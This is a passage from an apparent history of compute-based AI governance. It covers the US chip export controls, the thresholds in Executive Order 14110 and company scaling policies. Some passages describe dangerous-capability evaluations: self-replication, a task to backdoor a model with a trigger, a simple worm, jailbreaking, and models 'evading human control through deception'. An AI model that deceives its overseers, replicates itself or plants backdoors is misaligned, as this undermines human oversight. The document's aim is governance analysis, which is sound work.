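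Officials also had a reason to abandon these lists that was independent of CSET. After 2015, Intel could no longer sell its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. CSIS found that the university kept building leading supercomputers with banned Xeon chips obtained through shell companies. If the military can always buy through a civilian company, a government determined to keep chips from the military will eventually consider refusing them to everyone in China.

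The Trump administration had also developed the legal tools. It put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List in 2019, but suppliers could keep selling to it by shipping from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration expanded the foreign direct product rule so that TSMC could no longer make Huawei's chips. It also added SMIC to the list and pressed the Dutch government over ASML's machines. TIME described Biden's controls as intensifying this policy. McGuire, speaking as an insider, similarly said that his group had seen the chokepoint in the supply chain, while the Trump administration "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools".

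General rivalry with China would have kept up the pressure for controls, and any US government of the early 2020s would very likely have restricted what SMIC could buy. Four people told The Wire China that Biden instructed his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition, although he wanted the chip controls to be narrow. Both parties in Congress welcomed the rule, and Republicans asked for more.

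Much of this argument concerns chipmaking machines, Huawei and SMIC, while the case that CSET mattered is strongest for AI chips and timing. Without CSET, the United States would therefore most likely have tightened controls on Chinese chipmakers at about the same time, by adding companies to its export control lists. It would probably have set a countrywide limit on AI chips for China only after ChatGPT had made their importance obvious, perhaps in late 2023. But McGuire and Sullivan also wanted controls, and neither came from CSET, so losing one or two CSET people might have changed little.

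If late 2023 is about right, the earlier date made less difference for chips than for chipmaking machines. From the end of 2022 until the revision took effect in November 2023, Chinese companies could buy the A800 and the H800, a similar version of the H100, so the chip limits mainly left them with somewhat slower data transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2023 that a delay of even six months would have given Chinese factories time to buy key machines and stock up on parts. According to CSIS, the factories were already buying far more than they needed because they expected controls.

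### From verification to denial

Some early writers on compute had hoped to use it for verification. The 2022 rule used the same chokepoints to preserve the US lead over China, a policy CSIS summed up as "strangling with an intent to kill." In September, Sullivan had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the phrase when they explained the rule, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

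This is partly because the bureau can refuse a licence but cannot negotiate an arms-control treaty or require an American developer to test its models. The people from CSET had also mostly argued for an advantage for democracies rather than for verification, so they did not have to give up a safety proposal to get the rule through. Other researchers had proposed verification, which had no comparable group of supporters in the White House.

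Some in the safety community feared that the controls would worsen a race. A government that sees its rival make large sacrifices to keep it from having advanced AI is likely to conclude that advanced AI is worth having. It may then spend more on catching up and be less trusting of the rival's proposals to limit both sides. China retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals, and in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. SMIC had made the processor without the newest lithography machines, by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn.

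China was already trying to catch up before the October rule, which weakens that evidence. Years earlier, it had announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and promised its chip industry more than $100 billion. SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020, so it probably did not need the rule as a motive.

A better objection is that the rule gave American developers more time but did not require them to use any of it for safety tests. No other federal rule required such tests in October 2022. The controls also reduced what the United States could offer China, or inspect there, under any later agreement.

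## 2022 to 2023: a training-compute threshold enters a US executive order

On 30 October 2023, a year after the chip controls, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI issues ranging from visas to synthetic images. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require information from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues describe this as the first working example of a compute threshold.

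### How the idea developed

Anyone picking a threshold needed to know how much compute existing models had used. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (February 2022), by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues, supplied much of this information. It estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems since the 1950s. With such a list and the rate at which compute was growing, an official could see which models a given threshold would cover and guess how soon others would cross it.

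In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, asked how a government could enforce a rule on large training runs against a developer who wanted to break it. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model), he proposed that each AI chip should occasionally log a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the code and data that produced those weights. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the logs matched the declared training run. They would also need to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

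Sampling chips detects large training runs much more reliably than small ones. If a country has 500,000 AI chips and a developer secretly uses 5,000 of them, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 5,000. If the secret run uses only 500 chips, the chance drops to 26 per cent. Shavit's scheme therefore suited a rule with a high threshold, though it needed chip features that did not exist.

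OpenAI and Microsoft both endorsed compute thresholds in the same week of May 2023. Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed international oversight of projects above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold". Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate, as Pistillo and colleagues record.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July 2023, made the threshold part of a proposed system of regulation. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI led about two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Training compute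 was one option for deciding which models to cover, and an appendix gives 10^26 FLOP as an example. They kept revising the paper until a week after the executive order, so the example is weak evidence of where the order's number came from. Shavit was a co-author, as was Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, who a year later called compute thresholds "shortsighted".

Licensing already had support in the Senate. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body.

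Another proposal, by Janet Egan and Heim, gave some of the work to cloud companies. It borrowed from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious transactions. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can spot a very large training run without reading the customer's data. In January 2021, President Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department to write rules on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers, because hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order cites Trump's and uses its definitions of cloud services.

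### What section 4.2 required

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) contains three thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own:

- 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for training any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or proteins
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, counting its theoretical maximum speed, if the machines stand in one data centre and connect at more than 100 gigabits per second.

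The first two thresholds are total numbers of operations, and the third is a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly gives the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the speed the order set as its threshold for computing clusters.

At its theoretical maximum, a cluster exactly at the threshold would reach the model threshold in:

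10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs fall well short of the maximum. At half speed, it would take 23 days.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By that estimate, the order's general threshold was nearly five times as high, and a cluster at the order's threshold for computing clusters could have trained GPT-4 in about five days at half speed.

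No such cluster existed in October 2023. Reaching the threshold with 16-bit operations would have taken about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 320,000 of the older A100s. The order did not specify how many bits an operation should use, and the choice could decide whether a cluster counted. When xAI opened its Colossus cluster in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, it was about 1 per cent below the threshold at 16 bits and nearly twice the threshold at 8 bits.

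A developer could also cross the model threshold on a much smaller cluster. With 20,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, this would take about 117 days, and the company would have to report the model but not the cluster. The hypothetical model from earlier, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall just below the model threshold.

The threshold for biological models was low enough to include developers much smaller than the large AI companies. Training with 10^23 operations takes about 56,000 H100-hours with the chips at half their peak speed, or a little over three weeks on 100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $112,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Training with 10^26 operations would cost a thousand times more. But the reporting duty concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models that have at least tens of billions of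 parameters, work "across a wide range of contexts" and could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A specialised protein model might exceed 10^23 operations and meet few of these conditions.

The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. The first two were familiar to national security officials, while the third came from research on AI risk.

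Companies had to report three kinds of information about these models:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the risks.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, or "self-replication or propagation".

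At least until NIST issued its guidance, the order required companies to report any red-teaming results and describe their security measures, but not to conduct red-teaming or secure their weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) overstates this at one point, summarising the order as requiring companies to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights.

The rules for cloud companies were even narrower and covered only their foreign customers. The Commerce Department was to propose regulations requiring the companies to report customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department defined those models, a run had to exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign company training for 117 days on 20,000 rented H100s would not have counted because its cluster was too small.

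### An industrial survey as the legal basis

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the armed forces. It also lets the government demand information from companies to study what industry can produce. Section 4.2 of the executive order used this power for AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore had to justify safety reporting as research on the defence industry. Its explanation in the Federal Register (2024) begins with military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software that already use AI. The bureau argued that if defence companies are going to build these models into their products, the government needs to know that the models are available, reliable and hard to sabotage. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. The information would help officials decide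 "whether action is necessary to stimulate development of dual-use foundation models". Many researchers who had proposed reporting thresholds hoped instead that the reports would one day give a regulator grounds to slow a developer down.

### RAND and Alstott's six recommendations

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large non-profit that does much of its research for the US government, had played a key role in the order. Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, was by then RAND's president. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023, some of it for work on risks from advanced AI.

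In a letter to Matheny released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz summarises the Politico report and RAND's answer. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny said RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico reported that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had provided "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz wanted to show that RAND had too much influence, so his summary is unlikely to understate that influence. Politico's and RAND's accounts are compatible, since an initial recommendation can be a long draft, but neither shows how much of RAND's wording survived.

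Jeff Alstott made six recommendations in his Senate testimony of 19 September 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He was a senior information scientist at RAND and had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House and the National Security Council. Cruz's letter claims that the executive order "captures all six" recommendations.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
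|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and identify anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters of 10^20 operations per second, with no duty to secure them; planned cloud rules cover foreign customers only |
| 2. Makers of powerful models keep them secure during and after training, perhaps above 10^26 operations | The same number, but companies only report their security measures |
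| 3. Independent assessors review models before, during and after training, and unsafe models "could be held" | Companies report their own test results; no independent review and no power to hold a model |
| 4. Companies and government get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent |
| 5. Sellers of synthetic DNA and the machines that make it identify their customers | A framework to encourage screening, including of customers; federally funded researchers are to buy from sellers who follow it |
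| 6. Sellers screen orders over a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers sequences, with no set length |

The order addressed the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none in full. Alstott wanted companies to secure their models, submit to review and identify their customers. The order mostly required them to provide information, and on synthetic DNA it relied on the government's power as a funder. It was also far more lenient on clusters. At 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s have about a tenth of the computing speed at which the order required owners to report a cluster.

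The overlap in subjects is still good evidence of influence. Section 4 of the order covers chip clusters, training operations, cloud customers and mail-order DNA, and few people discussing AI in 2023 would have put all four in one short list of proposals. However, biosecurity specialists had worked on DNA screening for years, and the order refers to existing government guidance on it.

RAND's participation is undisputed, but its influence is less clear, because the White House had other sources for the same ideas. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies to test new models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to "self-replicate". The commitments applied to models more powerful than any already released, and named GPT-4 among the existing ones. Ben Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI, had written at CSET about compute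 as one of the three foundations of AI. Without RAND, the order would probably still have included some reporting duty for models beyond GPT-4, and quite possibly a compute threshold. Cluster reporting seems more likely to have depended on RAND, though the evidence is weak.

The research literature behind the threshold was small. In 2024 Heim and Koessler listed only four papers that discussed compute as a means of governing AI and suggested such thresholds. Heim co-wrote three of them, and only two of the four had appeared before the order. With so few people working on the subject, one or two could greatly influence policy if they were advising officials at the right moment.

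### Why 10^26?

Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of its numbers. People who had helped write such thresholds told ABC News that the thresholds were an imperfect way to separate the best current systems from a more powerful next generation. Alstott likewise described 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same approach of setting the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below GPT-5's expected compute, then testing every model that exceeds it.

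If officials wanted a power of ten for this purpose, 10^26 was close to the only option. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and 10^27 was almost 50 times GPT-4's estimated compute. With compute growing about fourfold a year, leading models would have taken nearly three years to reach 10^27, compared with a little over a year for 10^26. RAND may have supplied the number, but the match is weak evidence of that because the number is round.

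Neither the order nor Alstott's testimony identifies a dangerous ability that first appears at 10^26 operations. Scaling laws cannot be used to identify one either, because they predict loss rather than capability. The threshold was a reasonable guess about where to start looking. It was also easier to defend politically because it did not affect existing models or small companies.

Even less is known about the other two thresholds, which Alstott's testimony does not mention. Officials may have chosen 10^20 operations per second because a cluster of that speed could perform more than 10^26 operations within a month. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one, which suggests officials believed that specialised models become dangerous at a smaller scale, but the order does not explain why they chose that factor.

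### What the order left out

*Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed safety standards, reporting requirements and enforcement. The order required reporting and told NIST to write voluntary guidelines on safety and testing, but it omitted enforcement. No official could refuse permission for a training run, stop one that was under way or delay a release because of bad test results. Alstott, by contrast, had compared his proposed reviews to those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which examines rocket launches before they take place.

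The order required reports rather than licenses largely because it relied on the Defense Production Act, whose information-gathering power does not extend to licensing. A licensing agency like the one Altman had described would have needed an act of Congress, and Blumenthal and Hawley had published only an outline of a bill. The White House could order reports immediately, and officials who wanted more regulation could see them as a first step.

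Some supporters of compute thresholds wanted compute to decide no more than this. Like Pistillo and colleagues, Heim and Koessler regard compute as a first filter, and they judged the order largely consistent with this view. But a filter is useful only if it leads to some action, and the order didn't say what the government should do about a model that failed its tests.

### How far reporting went

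The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the duty. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. The order covered plans as well as finished models, so a company could be required to answer long before any of its training runs reached 10^26 operations.

The survey collected data only once, but the order had called for information "on an ongoing basis". In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the bureau would follow each notification with further questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have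 to confirm for seven more quarters that nothing had changed.

The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so it would have covered fewer clusters. Mayer Brown (2024) notes that failure to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would have been trivial compared with the cost of a training run over $100 million, but the risk of prison might have deterred executives.

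When the bureau made this proposal, nearly a year after the order, no publicly available model was known to have passed 10^26 operations, according to ABC News, although some companies had probably begun training one. Any reports on those models were confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had learned anything beyond what it knew from its voluntary arrangements with the same companies.

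The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began. A later order on AI and cybersecurity, number 14409, instead calls for classified benchmarking to decide which systems count as covered frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

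## 2022 to 2024: capability thresholds become company policy

Biden's executive order required companies to report their test results but did not specify what should happen if the results were alarming. About a month earlier, two organisations had published an approach to this problem that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. A developer would decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its existing safeguards, test for those abilities, and stop if better safeguards were not ready.

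### From dangerous-capability tests to a policy

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, set up a team called ARC Evals to test whether language models could do dangerous things. The team, which became independent in late 2023 and was renamed METR, specialised in "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model's ability to obtain money and computing power, copy itself onto new machines and deal with unfamiliar obstacles. The companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House included testing for this ability.

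*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, made the general case for such tests. Its co-authors included Christiano, Allan Dafoe and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to, and to use the results when deciding what to train and release. But such tests could prevent harm only if someone specified which results should lead to which decisions.

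METR had begun working on that in early 2023, with Christiano as an adviser, its policy director Chris Painter recalled in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy helped frame the idea and privately encouraged companies to adopt it.

Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals (now METR) explained the idea to the public in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Although Anthropic published first, it wrote that it had designed its policy "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It also consulted the RAND team preparing a report on how to protect model weights.

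Anthropic named METR as the source for its safety policy, and METR took part in the drafting, which is better evidence of influence than anything that links researchers to the number 10^26. Anthropic was already testing its models for help with biological weapons and had signed the White House commitments, so it would probably have published some kind of safety policy anyway. METR more likely contributed the policy's structure, especially the link between a test result and a pause.

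### How a scaling policy works

METR's post lists five components: limits (the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Biological weapons are the usual example for explaining how these components fit together.

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. Today such a person would probably fail. A future model might provide the help a human expert could, including step-by-step guidance and diagnosis of mistakes from photographs of the person's work.

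A capability threshold restates this scenario as a test of what a model can do. Karnofsky suggested setting the threshold where the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic's threshold was vaguer. The company defined a series of "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories, and put its current model, Claude 2, at the second. The third, ASL-3, covered any model that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

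Researchers can't ethically give the model to a group of novices and see how many of them make the weapon, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Researchers can give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat service to learn where advice helps most. The cheapest and most common method in 2024 was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of practical work.

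Capabilities can also grow between tests, so Anthropic added a safety margin. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements from adjustments made after training. Effective compute accounts for better methods, so if a new technique gives the same result with half the compute, a run of the same size that uses it counts double. Anthropic intended the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin.

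Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of compute and the tests give a warning from 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds no warning signs. The next test, at 396 units, gives the warning while the model is still about a third below the danger point. But nobody knew where the danger point was. To design a test that gives a warning at one sixth of that compute, a developer has to predict how abilities grow with compute, which cannot be done reliably from scaling laws.

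ASL-3 had a second threshold, for autonomy, which ARC Evals helped to design. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to alter another language model so that it insulted anyone who asked about its birthday and otherwise behaved normally. In another, it had to write a simple worm that spread to badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Allowing ten tries made the threshold easier to reach, since a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of its attempts has a slightly better than even chance of passing a given task.

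A model that crosses the biological threshold creates two problems. Users might trick it into helping them through the company's own service, a method known as jailbreaking, or thieves might copy its weights and strip out the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards dealt with each separately:

- Before training such a model, the company would make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights, and that even states could not do so without significant expense.
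- Before anyone used the model, including its own staff, leading experts would spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from it, and would have to fail. Software would watch for misuse, and the company would keep records of use for at least 30 days.

Anthropic also promised to fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly, for example within half the time an attacker would need to cause a catastrophe.

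If a test gave a warning before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the danger was real, it would resume only once the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But Anthropic wrote the tests and judged the results itself, and if it decided that a test had been too sensitive, it could write a new one and continue once the board had approved the change.

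METR also offered developers an escape clause in case cautious companies stopped while reckless ones carried on. A developer might continue its work if it considered the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, such as lobbying intensively for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's version was narrower. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

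### What the pause was for

Looking back in 2026, Karnofsky named three goals of the original effort. The first was to pressure companies, since a developer that has said it needs a safeguard by a certain point will work hard to have it by then. The second was to try out practices that regulators could later require. The third was to build agreement about which AI risks were serious and what would reduce them. A substantial voluntary pause without regulation was not a core goal.

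By then he worked at Anthropic and had led a revision that gave up much of the old pause commitment, so he had a reason to play it down. The documents of 2023 and 2024 only partly support his account, and they gave readers good reason to think the pause was the main point. METR's post gives the first two goals much more space than any prospect of a halt, and the escape clause was there from the start. But readiness to pause is one of the post's five components, and the post considers an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written in response to the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the first version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic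 harm" without adequate safeguards.

The first goal also depends partly on the pause. Painter argued that executives tend to treat safety and security as good publicity until they realise that a missing safeguard could delay the next model. He reported that such policies had led companies to hire more people for this work, and Anthropic said the same about itself. Both have a stake in the claim, but the mechanism is plausible. If executives privately expect never to pause, the only pressure left is the embarrassment of missing a published target, which Karnofsky thought would be enough.

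### OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind (2024) followed on 17 May 2024.

| METR's proposal | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Four levels, from "low" to "critical", for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy | Seven "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
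| Protections | Stronger security from "high" upwards; other safeguards must bring the risk score down | Scales of security and deployment measures, not yet matched to capabilities |
| Evaluation | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Aim of every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Response | After safeguards, no release above "medium" and no further development above "high" | Put work on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests |
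| Accountability | Advisory group recommends, chief executive decides, board can overrule; outside audits | Role of outsiders left to later versions |
| Escape clause | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI followed METR's outline fairly closely but allowed development to continue for longer. Its framework rated a model "high" if it could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course create a biological threat. OpenAI could not release such a model until safeguards brought the score down to "medium", but it could keep making the model more capable under stronger security. Development had to stop only if a model reached "critical", for example by being able to help anyone at all create a known threat, and safeguards did not reduce that risk to "high". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a largely favourable review from the same month, judged the critical thresholds too high and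 warned that the framework depended on people honouring its spirit.

Google DeepMind's framework had a bigger gap. It described dangerous capabilities in some detail and set out five levels of security, with approximate equivalents in RAND's scheme, but did not say which capability required which level. A promise to stop when the appropriate safeguards are missing means little until the company says what they are. Google DeepMind acknowledged this and planned to match capabilities to security levels in a later version. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique from 2024, adds that the company's tests were to leave a margin of at least six times effective compute. The tests were also sixfold apart, so the minimum margin leaves nothing to spare. In the earlier example, a model that showed no warning sign at 99 units would next be tested at 594, just short of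 the danger at 600.

OpenAI linked to METR's post and credited other organisations with publishing responsible scaling policies. All three companies timed their tests by multiples of effective compute, an unusual detail that they probably did not choose independently. They may have copied it from one another, though, and OpenAI's persuasion category appears in neither METR's post nor Anthropic's policy. The idea also had advocates inside Google DeepMind. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the company's announcement of its framework, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), had written the 2018 research agenda at Oxford. Companies that employ members of the research community can adopt its ideas without outside lobbying.

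### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government promoted the idea under a slightly different name, "responsible capability scaling". Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued a paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which included the practice among those such policies might contain. In Google DeepMind's later summary, developers should identify the capability levels that pose heightened risk, detect when models reach them, plan safeguards in advance and involve outsiders where appropriate. This is very close to METR's proposal, and METR was already citing a speech by the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as part of the same discussion. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* lists the British government with METR, Christiano and Karnofsky among the pioneers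 of the approach.

(OpenAI told the summit that it preferred to call its own version a "risk-informed development policy", because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without any increase in scale.)

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to adopt a practice that three companies had already begun. Google DeepMind had released its framework just before the summit and planned to discuss it there, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The first signatories included Meta, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, none of which had close ties to the safety community. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

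Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it would reduce them, and describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

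On paper this promise is firmer than METR's proposal, because the text Karnofsky quotes has no escape clause. Companies are also asked to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to give examples of intolerable risks. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The text also includes no penalty for breaking the promise. Because a company could sign without risking much, its signature is poor evidence that it had accepted METR's reasoning, though signing did oblige it to write something that outsiders could compare with its rivals' policies.

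Some companies were still publishing as the deadline arrived, and Painter called the result a "pseudo-standard". OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) added little, restating the "medium" and "high" limits the company had set in 2023. The promise could be hard for small developers to keep. One person told Painter that a start-up with about 30 employees might have to stop its research and put everybody to work on security.

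Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others also supported the idea in 2024, when they recommended "if-then commitments" in a policy paper in *Science*. Karnofsky took the term from that paper.

### The objections

The argument over scaling policies was fiercest in October 2023. Much of it took place on web forums where members of the safety community criticise one another's plans, and most of the critics there thought the policies required too little.

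Critics pointed out that the commitments were voluntary and that the companies could rewrite them. One called the escape clause a "white knight clause" that voided the commitment, because every developer believes the world is safer if it leads. METR and Karnofsky largely conceded the first point. METR wrote in its post that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. METR's safeguard for the escape clause was that a company would have to admit to its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause. This would deter a company with a weak case more than one whose rivals were obviously dangerous, which is roughly what a good clause should do. But the company would still judge whether the conditions were met.

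Even supporters disagreed about whether Anthropic's policy could ever cause a pause. Sceptics argued that the company could complete the required security measures whenever it chose, so it would never have to pause. Defenders replied that training would have to wait if a model approached ASL-3 before those measures were finished. They agreed that the commitment would mean more once Anthropic had defined ASL-4, which it had promised to do before training an ASL-3 model. Two participants in the debate opened a prediction market on the question.

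A more technical complaint was that the policies stated no acceptable level of risk. American nuclear reactor designs must meet a theoretical limit of one accident with core damage in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy had no comparable number, so an outsider could not tell how likely a catastrophe would be even if the company did everything it promised. One critic, who worked on AI standards, compared METR's five components with ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, under which an organisation first decides how much risk it may take and then measures itself against that limit. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction, and reported answers of up to 5 per cent a year. A handful of acquaintances is a weak sample, but the companies had published no estimates of their own.

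The best reply is that nobody could have calculated the probability of a catastrophe. Engineers know how reactors work and have decades of data on how their parts fail, but Anthropic admitted in 2023 that experts disagreed about which threats from language models were realistic, which capabilities mattered and how to test for them. A figure such as one in 10,000 would have been a guess presented as an engineering estimate, whereas a developer can at least try to test whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory. This explains the missing number but does not excuse phrases as loose as "substantially increase". Karnofsky's suggestion of a 10 per cent chance of success shows that a policy could be more definite without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

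The critics also objected that the policies let a company keep going until a test showed danger, when it ought to have to show that each step was safe. Supporters answered that a model's failure on an easy test is itself evidence of safety, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about biology is very unlikely to be able to coach a terrorist. That argument was fairly strong for the models of 2023, but it weakens with every generation that passes the easy tests. It also depends on the testers having got the best performance out of the model, and Karnofsky accepted that they could probably never be certain of that.

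The most politically important objection was that scaling policies might replace regulation. Some readers found the name misleading, since "responsible scaling" implied that rapid scaling could be responsible. They expected companies to offer politicians a weak version as proof that the companies had the risks under control, and doubted that politicians would notice how it differed from a strong one, because the differences were in the details. On 26 October 2023 METR edited its post to say that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". A footnote explained that readers had worried about this and about the impression that a conditional pause was as good as an immediate one would be if the world could reliably achieve it.

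Karnofsky argued that the policies would help regulators, who could start from practices companies had already tried. He wanted the law to be stricter than anything developers would impose on themselves. In September 2024 he still thought it was probably too early for a law to prescribe specific if-then commitments, and guessed the practices might be mature enough in about two years.

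## 2023 to 2024: Europe, California and the dispute over what compute measures

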